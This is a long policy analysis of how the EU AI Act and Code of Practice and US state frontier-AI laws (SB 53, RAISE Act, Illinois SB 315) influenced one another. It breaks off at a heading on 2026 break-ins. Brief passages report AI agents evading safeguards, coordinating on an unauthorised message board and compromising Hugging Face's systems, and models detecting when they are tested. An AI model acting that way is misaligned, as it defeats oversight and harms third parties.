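But xAI may have changed its wording without changing much else. Two consecutive sentences about accepting risk match, word for word, sentences in a document OpenAI published a month earlier. One of them refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but xAI's document contains no such tiers. Its description of manipulation risk also matches Google's. xAI probably copied its competitors, though all three could have used a common source. Templates exist, such as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly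 on the Code and which anyone may copy.

Meta refused to sign the Code because, its global affairs chief Joel Kaplan said, it included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025)). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* accordingly looks closer to California's rules. In it, Meta uses the 10^26 threshold, promises to protect employees who report catastrophic dangers, and provides for reports to the authorities on risks from internal use.

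But Meta also borrowed from the Code. It will update its framework at least every twelve months, and whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". This is almost identical to the Code's rule for reassessing a framework.

The same revision loosened Meta's most important commitment, changing its response to a model at the critical risk threshold from "Stop" in 2025 to "Develop with Mitigations" in 2026. Meta also added loss of control as a risk area and named the executives responsible for decisions, so the new version is not weaker in every respect. These laws can give a company reason to write a more detailed policy without making it keep its strictest commitment.

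### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed AI disclosures from a much larger group of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that nearly half of the companies that cited the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, with more of these in the United States than in any other country. The percentage applies only to companies that cited the Act, so it does not mean that nearly half of the sample were foreign companies following it.

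Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) described these foreign companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but being based outside the EU does not by itself exempt them. The Act also applies to companies elsewhere that sell AI products in the EU or whose products' output people use there. An American company that sells hiring software in Germany may cite the Act because it has to comply. If it gave a customer in Texas the same protections without a law there requiring them, that would be spillover.

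Companies can also cite a law for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as warning investors about future costs, and the opinion article itself warns that "influence is not the same as impact". Most companies in the sample use AI rather than train frontier models. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that even the detailed safety frameworks they scored may not match what companies do, and a brief mention in a disclosure is weaker evidence still.

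### Products held back from Europe

The Brussels Times article says that some American firms responded to earlier European digital laws by redesigning only their European services or making separate versions for Europe, but it gives no examples.

In 2024, Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, and released them there in 2025. Meta also withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU in 2024, citing Europe's unpredictable regulatory environment. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, individuals living in the EU and companies based there had no rights to those models.

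Neither company blamed the Act's duties for frontier models, which did not yet apply. The cases still show that a company can treat the European market separately when the benefit is large enough. Testing a model for Europe also covers users elsewhere, but a developer has no European duty to test a model it keeps out of Europe.

When Google signed the Code, it warned that the Code and the Act could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe (Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*). Google was making a prediction, and it was also lobbying for lighter rules, so its warning is not evidence that the rules have delayed a frontier model.

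### What compliance costs

Nagrath, whose article for ITIF argues that the Act's costs fall mostly on American companies, counts 12 developers with models that have probably crossed the EU's compute threshold. Seven are American and one is European.

These figures indicate which companies will pay, but not how much. The potential fines don't indicate the amount either, since a company that complies pays none. An estimate of compliance cost would have to include the extra staff, tests and delays that the Act causes, and exclude safety work that a developer would have done anyway.

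The developers' statements suggest that the extra cost is modest. When OpenAI backed the Code and Anthropic backed SB 53, each said it already did much of what the rules required. Anthropic also called the Code an example of flexible standards that preserve innovation. Companies have reason to exaggerate how responsible they already were, but these statements still count against Nagrath's argument because they come from the companies said to bear the burden.

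If the rules cost little because developers already did what they require, then they have changed little, in Europe or elsewhere. That would also weaken the case that European law has made American models safer. Higher costs would suggest that the rules had changed companies' conduct more, but would also give companies more reason to limit those changes to Europe.

### From compliance to politics

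A company that already complies with one law has less to lose from a similar law elsewhere, and may want its competitors to face the same costs. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits the first idea. Less than a week after publishing its compliance document, it released *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposes a national standard based on the state laws. But OpenAI could also have wanted one national law to avoid dealing with several state regulators, whether or not it already complied with one state's law.

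Anthropic gave the clearest statement of the second idea. In December 2025, it said that SB 53 ensures developers can't quietly abandon their commitments "as competition intensifies", and it called for a federal law with similar requirements. But Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before the law bound anyone, so its preference for such requirements did not come from being bound by them.

Google has a related reason to want rules that bind its competitors. It says in its framework that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant companies adopt them. When it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it also considers whether similar models with few safeguards are already available, so lax competitors can lower Google's own standard. Google does not ask for a law in the framework, however.

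Customers may reward compliance too. Dion Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, told CIO Dive that large companies already favour AI vendors that can demonstrate disciplined testing. Developers that have paid for such testing could see a legal requirement to do it as an advantage over competitors that have not.

Other companies still objected to rules that already applied to them or soon would. When it signed the safety chapter, xAI called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental" to innovation, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*. Meta rejected the whole Code two weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

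No frontier developer seems to have said publicly that complying with European rules made it more willing to accept an American law. OpenAI came closest in its August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, where it used the European Code as a reason for California to exempt the Code's signatories from the state's requirements.

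## What followed victories and defeats among American states and in Congress

Between September 2024 and July 2026, American governors vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed three, and the Senate rejected a plan to block state AI laws. The effects of one decision on later ones should be easier to find here than between Europe and the United States, because the states share a language, a legal tradition and a federal government that could overrule them all. The politicians involved also gave public reasons for their decisions, which can be compared with the changes in the next bill or proposal.

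### The veto of SB 1047

In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of the case for SB 1047. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that the state needed safety protocols, and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of those models, regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

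*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compared the new frontier AI bills that three states had by July 2025: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Michigan. These bills mainly required developers to publish their safety plans. None of them revived SB 1047's most controversial provisions. They left out developers' liability for critical harms their models caused or materially enabled, the shutdown requirement that had set off a dispute about open-source models, and the duties on cloud companies that had raised fears of surveillance.

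In his veto message, Newsom had criticised a threshold based on size, but SB 53 kept one. He had not criticised liability, shutdown or the duties on cloud companies. The drafters seem to have responded more to the wider fight over SB 1047 than to his written reasons. Phillips-Robins and Singer also attribute the new focus on transparency partly to that fight.

New York legislators went ahead with an AI bill despite Newsom's veto. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, gave AI companies an early draft in about October 2024, within weeks of the veto, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The bill was not especially mild. It required outside audits when it was introduced, MultiState notes, and the version the legislature passed still banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models.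 Bores said he acted because companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House, which would have been a reason to legislate whatever Newsom did.

California's veto apparently didn't make New York more cautious about acting alone, as it should have if states were mainly competing for AI companies. The events fit better with the theory that states learn from one another, which predicts that a bill's defeat leads to milder bills elsewhere. But Bores's first draft came so soon after the veto that he may have settled most of it beforehand.

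### What Newsom's experts told him

The clearest consequence of the veto was in California. Newsom commissioned a report from academics the same month, and Bommasani and colleagues published the final version on 17 June 2025. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify", an idea they took from industries where companies had known more than the public. In tobacco, suppressed research had limited consumers' choices and undermined state policy, and in energy, companies had documented climate risks internally. Bommasani and colleagues also cited pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belt requirements as rules that had supported both innovation and public trust.

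The report recommended more public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, a system for reporting harms after a model's release, and thresholds that officials could revise. It advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as search engines.

One section of the report covers what had changed since the veto. Models had improved by using more computing power while answering, not just during training. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Anthropic had added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and new evidence suggested that models could often detect when they were being tested. This was roughly the analysis that Newsom had said SB 1047 lacked, so he could now sign a frontier bill without contradicting himself.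 But if the evidence of danger had grown that much in nine months, he might have signed one even without the report.

Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 three weeks after the report came out, adding a duty to publish safety protocols. The law that Newsom signed in September follows the report more closely on disclosure, whistleblowers and incidents than on outside assessment. Maclachlan (2025), in *California's AI laws are setting national trend*, calls the law a compromise that used the expert group's ideas. The veto therefore delayed regulation in California by about a year and changed its form. This is good evidence that a defeat can shape the next bill, but the same senator and governor were involved both times, so it does not show an effect on another jurisdiction.

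### SB 53 and the rewriting of New York's bill

When Newsom signed SB 53, the RAISE Act had been awaiting Governor Hochul's decision since June. That same day, Bores and Gounardes said in a statement, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), that California had proved safeguards on advanced AI were "both necessary and possible" and that it was now New York's turn. Transformer reported the following week that insiders thought Hochul was unlikely to veto the bill outright, especially after SB 53, but worried that she would weaken it.

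New York's procedure made that easy, because a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the entire bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. At first she treated this as her best offer, but the legislators refused it.

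| Subject | Bill passed in June | Hochul's proposal | Agreement in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the deadline applies | Also when a developer believes a threat is imminent | Only after a definite incident | Also when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred |
| Test for the largest developers | Spending on computing | Revenue | Revenue |
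| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release | No ban | No ban |
| Describing how a developer deals with risks | Many parts "in detail" | How it "approaches" them | How it "handles" them, "in detail" |

As the last row shows, the small differences between the two states' otherwise matching sentences on safety frameworks were concessions that the sponsors had to bargain for. Gounardes also pointed to the new state office, which has broader authority than its counterpart in California.

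Hochul said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, also welcomed the alignment with California as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. Neither could have made this argument if Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as well. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call the result a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". Adam Thierer had used the term "Sacramento Effect" in Congress as a warning.

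The rival explanation for the changes is lobbying. Andrews reports that they followed pressure from the technology industry, which had been campaigning against the RAISE Act since before SB 53 was law. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) also points out that Hochul regularly uses the amendment process to sign bills she might otherwise veto. She would probably have weakened the bill even without SB 53. But lobbying alone doesn't explain why she proposed California's wording, so SB 53 almost certainly changed what New York's law contains. The evidence that it saved the law from a veto is weaker, and consists mainly of what unnamed insiders expected.

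California's law, SB 53, helped both sides in Albany, because sponsors could cite it to show that regulation was feasible and opponents could argue that it already went far enough. Bores said afterwards that the negotiations had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", contrary to what some in the industry had claimed.

SB 53 did not cause every loss in New York, however. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that the state passed an audit requirement and then quietly stripped it from the RAISE Act. Phillips-Robins and Singer found no such requirement in the bill in July 2025, so legislators must have removed it before they passed the bill, three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

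### Why Illinois added an audit

Illinois is the only state whose legislature first approved a frontier AI bill after California's SB 53 became law. New York's legislature had already approved its bill by then. Illinois is therefore the only success so far that could be evidence that California's victory encouraged another legislature to act.

Governor Pritzker said he signed SB 315 because the federal government had not acted. He said Congress and the president should have passed a similar law, but many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York account for about 40% of the American AI market, which they argued was enough to create a national standard in practice. That argument depends on California and New York having already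 passed nearly the same rules, since Illinois could not have set a national standard alone.

Illinois legislators did not get the idea from SB 53, though. Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that policymakers in Illinois were already considering a bill with published safety protocols and annual outside audits. Recent events also gave the sponsors new arguments. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the House, cited an attack that used AI against a municipal water utility, Anthropic's Mythos model, and what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting. He could have used these examples to argue for the bill even if California had done nothing.

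The law differs most from the earlier ones in requiring an audit, which legislators had tried and failed to enact in SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The NYU centre, which supports the law, replies that the audit is fairly modest and that companies have until 2028 to prepare. Auditors will check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, conceded that a company could follow its framework and still release something dangerous.

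Support from OpenAI and Anthropic may explain why the audit survived this time. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told a Senate committee that California, New York and Illinois could lead on "aligned frameworks" that would set a national direction. The company was supporting a third version of rules it already had to follow in California, so the earlier laws may have reduced its resistance. OpenAI may also have preferred three similar laws to three different ones. In either case, SB 53, which had helped weaken New York's law, would have helped produce a stricter one in Illinois.

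### Did the sponsors coordinate?

The process behind the three laws was less orderly than the GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests. It describes them as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set", in which California supplied transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. But Bores and Gounardes had passed their own bill before California finished SB 53, and they accepted California's text only because Hochul insisted.

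Some people worked on more than one law. Wisor's organisation, the Secure AI Project, had co-sponsored SB 53. Such people could have passed drafts and advice between Sacramento and Springfield without leaving a public record.

In September 2026, Wiener, Bores and Didech published a letter also signed by Gounardes and by Mary Edly-Allen, who had sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois Senate. The California State Senate's announcement, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, cites reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The five legislators asked the leading developers to agree on a pace for building more powerful models until safety research catches up, and to let third parties verify their compliance. They said that such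 an agreement would not replace state, federal or international action.

The letter shows that the sponsors now work together loosely, but it came after all three laws, and in it they ask companies for a voluntary pact rather than proposing legislation. According to the announcement, New York "built on SB 53" with the RAISE Act. That is true of the version Hochul demanded but not of the one Bores and Gounardes wrote.

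### Attempts to stop the states

Opponents of state AI laws had their main chance to block them in the summer of 2025, when the federal budget bill included a moratorium. It would have broadly restricted states from enforcing laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its backers cut it from ten years to five before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The vote is weak evidence of senators' views on frontier rules, because the moratorium would also have affected many other kinds of AI law.

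Wiener published the stronger version of SB 53 a week after the Senate vote against the moratorium. The vote may have influenced the timing, since Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote at the time that state legislators believed they had a window to act. But the expert report from June or the committee hearing on 16 July could also explain the date. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while the moratorium was still pending. The vote probably mattered more for blocking a moratorium that could have made SB 53 and the RAISE Act unenforceable for years than for prompting state legislation.

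President Trump's executive order of December 2025 did not stop New York from regulating AI either. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026) notes that Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. She had until the end of the month to sign, so the order may not have affected her timing, but she used it politically, writing on X that the federal government didn't care about protecting people from AI and that she did.

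The GW Regulatory Studies Center claims that the order narrowed legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. This is plausible, because executive agencies could threaten to withhold federal money, but the centre does not say which provisions changed or who changed them because of the order. The dates also raise doubts. Colorado's legislators had postponed their 2024 law on discriminatory uses of AI before Trump signed the order, as Maclachlan reported that October, and the governor of Texas had signed that state's AI law in June 2025. The order could have influenced later amendments in either state, but it cannot explain a delay or compromise that preceded it.

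Showing that the order deterred frontier laws would require an example of a state that was about to pass one but gave up, ideally one where a legislator named the order as the reason. GW's account does not identify such a state.

### From the state laws to a federal bill

The three state laws also gave Congress a model. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 closely tracks their provisions on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and California's 15-day reporting deadline. Its audit requirement goes further than Illinois's. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year and again every six months. The auditor would judge whether their safeguards were adequate, as well as whether they had followed their own plans.

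The draft's three-year preemption clause would affect the same three state laws most, as some of its supporters intended. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who joined in releasing the draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan, according to LawAI. The state laws therefore seem to have influenced the draft both as a source of text and as the problem that Republicans wanted to solve.

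Trahan's own explanation, the capabilities of Mythos, can account for her interest in frontier safety but not for the draft's resemblance to SB 53.

The influence has not yet produced a federal law. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026). On 23 July its sponsors introduced the frontier rules separately as the FRONTIER Act, with audits, incident reports and uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends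 in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The bills that stalled

Counting only enacted laws overstates California's influence, because it leaves out states whose bills did not pass. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's frontier bill in June 2025. It included an annual audit and whistleblower protections but no duty to report incidents. In Massachusetts, drafters brought their bill closer to SB 53 once California's text was available. Neither bill had passed by June 2026, when CSIS compared them with the enacted laws.

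Virginia legislators considered a licensing system for independent AI auditors, similar to the one in the federal draft, but the bill they enacted in 2026 only requires a state commission to study the idea. Illinois legislators chose SB 315 over SB 3444, which would have accepted European safety requirements.

New York's legislature had voted before Newsom signed SB 53. Of the other three states with a comparable frontier bill, Illinois enacted one and Michigan and Massachusetts had not. One out of three is too few to say that California's victory made legislatures more likely to act, especially as Illinois had been considering the subject beforehand. There is much better evidence that California's law influenced what other bills said. New York took California's text, Illinois and the federal draft followed it on most points, and even the stalled Massachusetts bill moved in the same direction.

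### Conditions that Europe lacks

Hochul could offer the RAISE Act's sponsors a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53 because a clause written for California law works in New York law with few changes. Both states write laws in English and let an attorney general seek civil penalties from companies. A European drafter who copied SB 53 would have to fit it into the AI Act, which has different categories of provider and its own regulator. Language may be a smaller obstacle, since EU officials do much of their drafting in English.

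Hochul could also demand a different text after the legislature had voted, which no politician in Brussels can do alone.

The role of party is harder to assess. Democrats governed California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their laws, and Hochul and Pritzker could present themselves as acting where Trump and Congress would not. But Democrats also govern Massachusetts, which has not passed such a law. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators, only about 2% of those they invited, and studied AI laws from 2019 to 2022 in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that the parties often cooperated at first, partly because legislators deferred to academics, but cooperated less as proposals moved from soft measures to stricter ones. The vote on SB 315 suggests that Illinois Republicans still considered it a softer measure to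 require developers to publish a plan and pay an auditor, or that the support of the two best-known developers reassured them.

European parties have allies in Washington but no members in American state legislatures. European legislators also have not joined Wiener, Bores and Didech in sponsoring one another's bills.

The threat of federal preemption may be the most important difference. It gave the states a common opponent and a reason to align their laws, since three matching laws are harder to dismiss as a patchwork than conflicting ones. It also gave companies a reason to accept aligned state laws, which Congress might later turn into a single national standard. Congress cannot preempt the AI Act, so European legislators have no similar reason to match California's wording.

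## What followed victories and defeats across the Atlantic

When Governor Hochul rewrote New York's bill, the new text matched California's and the politicians explained why. There is less evidence for possible influence across the Atlantic, mostly dates and what officials said at the time. A link counts here as documented if a participant or an official record ties a decision to an event on the other side. It is plausible if the dates fit and somebody had a motive, but another explanation works about as well. It is unsupported if there is little evidence beyond the dates, or if the dates rule it out.

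### The SB 1047 veto and the drafting of the Code

The day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Commission named the experts who would draft the Code of Practice. The best-known American attempt to regulate frontier models had just failed, so the drafters had some reason to write a milder text.

There is no sign that the veto of SB 1047 influenced the EU's Code of Practice. The final Code includes two ideas that SB 1047 contained and SB 53 later left out: some kind of compulsory outside check, and a rule against releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable. If the veto had frightened the Code's drafters, they would probably have dropped these two ideas first.

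In November 2024, ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, used California's SB 1047 to argue that the AI Act reflects needs that are "not translatable to other jurisdictions" (ECIPE, 2024). It warned that the bill could mislead the public into thinking AI was already under effective control. Newsom had made almost the same objection in his veto message, though ECIPE could have arrived at it independently. But ECIPE was advising other governments not to copy Europe, which gave the Code's drafters no reason to change anything.

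### American pressure on the Code

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies" would be a "terrible mistake". A month later the Code's chairs published their third draft. Fortune compared it with the earlier versions:

| Draft | Disinformation and elections | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First | Developers must treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk | A systemic risk |
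| Second | Large-scale manipulation that threatens rights or democratic values, such as election interference, is a systemic risk | A systemic risk |
| Third | Risks to democratic processes are for "potential consideration" | For "potential consideration" |

On 25 March, current and former members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, in protest. They said that providers of the most powerful models had to assess these risks, and that making the tests voluntary was "dangerous, undemocratic". Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act and the first to sign, told Fortune that there was pressure from the United States. He thought it naive to try to satisfy the Trump administration this way, "because it would never be enough".

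The sequence fits his suspicion, but the softening started before Vance spoke. The second draft, from December 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, no longer mentioned disinformation by name. Companies were also asking for a shorter list of compulsory risks. Benifei's group got part of what it wanted. The final Code names harmful manipulation as a risk developers must assess, but discrimination did not return to that list.

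In April the US Mission to the EU, which represents the American government in Brussels, sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Kroet reported that the Commission confirmed receiving it. The third draft had been out for weeks by then, so the letter cannot explain that draft, but it could help explain why the final Code, due on 2 May, appeared only on 10 July. In Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, an AI Office official attributed the delay instead to "a number of requests" to the Commission for a longer consultation. The article does not identify who made them.

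The same official had not noticed American companies changing their attitude to the Code because of the new administration. Meta said it would not sign because of problems with the draft, though it announced this in the same month as Vance's speech, which might suggest that the new administration influenced the decision.

Commission officials denied that they were giving in to Washington, though they were mostly answering a slightly different charge. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied "structural favouring" in response to a complaint about companies' access to the drafters. Virkkunen had said that the EU applied its technology rules fairly to companies from any country, and Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that the EU could not trade away human rights or democracy to placate the United States. Both stated principles but did not explain why a particular clause changed. Virkkunen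 was more direct in February 2025, when she told the Financial Times that the EU was cutting red tape on its own initiative, not because of American pressure.

The American government did not stop the Code. The duties it explains began to apply on 2 August 2025, the date Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gave when the final text came out. Most of the large American developers signed the Code. The American government plausibly contributed to the weaker third draft and the ten-week delay, but there is no good evidence that it determined what the final Code required.

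### What Brussels withdrew and what it delayed

On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue for compensation. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output, a link that victims might otherwise have been unable to prove.

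The Commission almost certainly decided to withdraw the directive before Vance spoke, since it spends weeks or months preparing a work programme, although the timing made the withdrawal look like a concession. It said it withdrew the directive because it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and Council. Some governments and companies also doubted that the directive was needed after the EU revised its product liability law in 2024 to cover software. Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the directive in Parliament, accused the Commission of favouring big technology companies, a charge more about lobbying than about pressure from Washington. The evidence does not support the claim that the speech influenced the decision. The Commission may plausibly have anticipated the new administration's hostility, but no document links that to the withdrawal.

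The delay of the high-risk rules is harder to interpret because so many people asked for it. These rules, which cover AI uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply under the AI Act from 2 August 2026. In early July 2025, executives from Airbus, Mistral AI and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year pause, both for these rules and for the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused, but on 19 November it proposed a delay for the high-risk rules only, and Parliament and Council agreed to one in 2026. One of the delayed duties requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. According to Uuk, it now applies from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned.

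Two events between the refusal and the proposal might explain the change. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. He complained about laws on digital services and digital markets but did not name the AI Act. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

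The EU's choice of what to delay is better evidence of why it acted than the timing is. The US Mission had attacked the Code, which covers general-purpose models, and the duties on those models fall mostly on American companies. Yet the Digital Omnibus left the frontier duties untouched (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The delay helped a much larger group of companies, many of them European, which would be strange if American pressure had been the main cause.

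European pressure doesn't fully explain the choice either, since the executives had asked for both pauses and got only one. The Commission's explanation fits better. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so companies did not know in detail how to comply, whereas model developers had been able to consult the Code since July 2025.

The Commission may also have hoped to please Washington, but in December 2025, a month after the proposal, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral AI as a possible target. Benifei had predicted that concessions would not be enough. The American threats are well documented, but their effect on the high-risk rules is plausible but unproven. European lobbying and late standards probably mattered more.

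### Britain's postponed bill

Britain left the EU in 2020, so it can write its own AI law. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the plan that July. It has still not passed a frontier AI law.

In February 2025, Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers had delayed an AI bill expected before the previous Christmas. They linked the delay to the government's wish to align with the Trump administration, and said ministers were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Two weeks earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement. Publicly, the government said it was still refining its proposals.

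The second delay reportedly had a different cause. In June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, decided on a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which pushed legislation back by at least another year. The government was then in a long fight with the House of Lords, musicians and writers over the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

The United States plausibly influenced Britain's first delay. The evidence for this is better than for any of the EU cases, because people in the governing party reportedly cited Washington as a reason. Britain also had more to lose than the EU from a quarrel with Washington, since it was seeking a trade deal alone. However, the party sources spoke anonymously, and an official record of the decision might show different reasons. The copyright dispute is enough to explain the second delay.

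### Did the European Code shape SB 53?

Senator Wiener's expanded version of SB 53 is dated 8 July 2025, two days before the final Code was published, so only an earlier draft of the Code could have influenced the bill. The chairs had released the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March and taken comments until the end of that month.

The final Code could have influenced later versions. According to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks bills, Californian legislators amended SB 53 again on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. This is what they changed:

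| Provision | 8 July | 17 July | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Not mentioned | Developers must describe them | Developers must describe them |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Review of the safety framework | No schedule | No schedule | At least yearly |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
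| Loss of control that damages only property | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

The amendments of 17 July gave SB 53 capability thresholds and an outside check, both of which the Code has, within a week of the Code's publication. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which explains the amendments, shows that the committee was willing to credit companies and other states, but it does not credit the Code for any of the changes. For the thresholds, the committee quoted safety documents in which Google and OpenAI had measured new models against their own thresholds, and called such thresholds "ubiquitous". It based the outside check, an audit, on the California expert report, and added that New York's RAISE Act and SB 1047 had included audits. It also noted that Anthropic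 had recently used the $100 million revenue test that the amendments introduced.

In September the bill mostly moved away from European rules. Legislators removed the audit, cut most of the penalty, and shortened the list of reportable incidents. IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* notes that the list is now much narrower than the EU's. The new confidential summaries resemble the European practice of reporting privately to a regulator, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them that month among changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns.

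The remaining provision, the yearly review, is the most likely to have been borrowed. It appeared only after the Code was final, and the Code has a similar twelve-month cycle for reassessing a framework. But annual reviews are so common in regulation that the drafters hardly needed to copy one from the Code.

### What Californians said about Europe

Legislators mostly credit domestic sources for their bills. In the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they credited the governor's expert report, testimony at their own hearings and the companies' voluntary frameworks, but did not mention the EU. In a letter quoted in the Senate's floor analysis, the bill's sponsors wrote that the expert report "forms the foundation for SB 53". They traced some required parts of a safety plan to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores developers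 on how much they disclose. Rishi Bommasani, who led that project, was also vice-chair for transparency in the drafting of the Code. So one of the Code's drafters influenced SB 53, but through work he had done in California.

The exception is the privacy committee's July remark about drawing inspiration from the AI Act's flexible scope. The committee repeated the remark in September without saying what the inspiration was. By then, only the Department of Technology's yearly advisory report remained of California's best-documented European idea.

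Senator Scott Wiener's office mentioned Europe to distinguish SB 53 from the AI Act. In its September 2025 press release *What They Are Saying*, the office said that companies disclose their safety plans privately under the AI Act, while SB 53 makes them publish less detailed versions. This slightly overstates the difference, because companies that sign the Code must usually publish at least a summary. The office also called SB 53 the first law in the world to require reports of AI systems that dangerously deceive their developers.

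A politician promoting a world first has little reason to credit Brussels. The same goes for Newsom. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office presented the signing as further proof that California was a "world leader". Silence about Europe in a press release is therefore weak evidence. It is stronger evidence in a committee analysis, because staff are supposed to explain to legislators where an idea came from.

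Newsom's office almost certainly knew about the Code, because OpenAI had urged Newsom to accept it in place of California's rules. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* compared that request to a free pass.

The AI Act's influence on the July version of SB 53 is documented, though legislators later removed most of what it had influenced. It is barely plausible that the Code influenced the yearly review, and no evidence supports such influence on the rest of the law. Nothing suggests that Newsom signed because Europe had acted.

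### The break-ins of 2026

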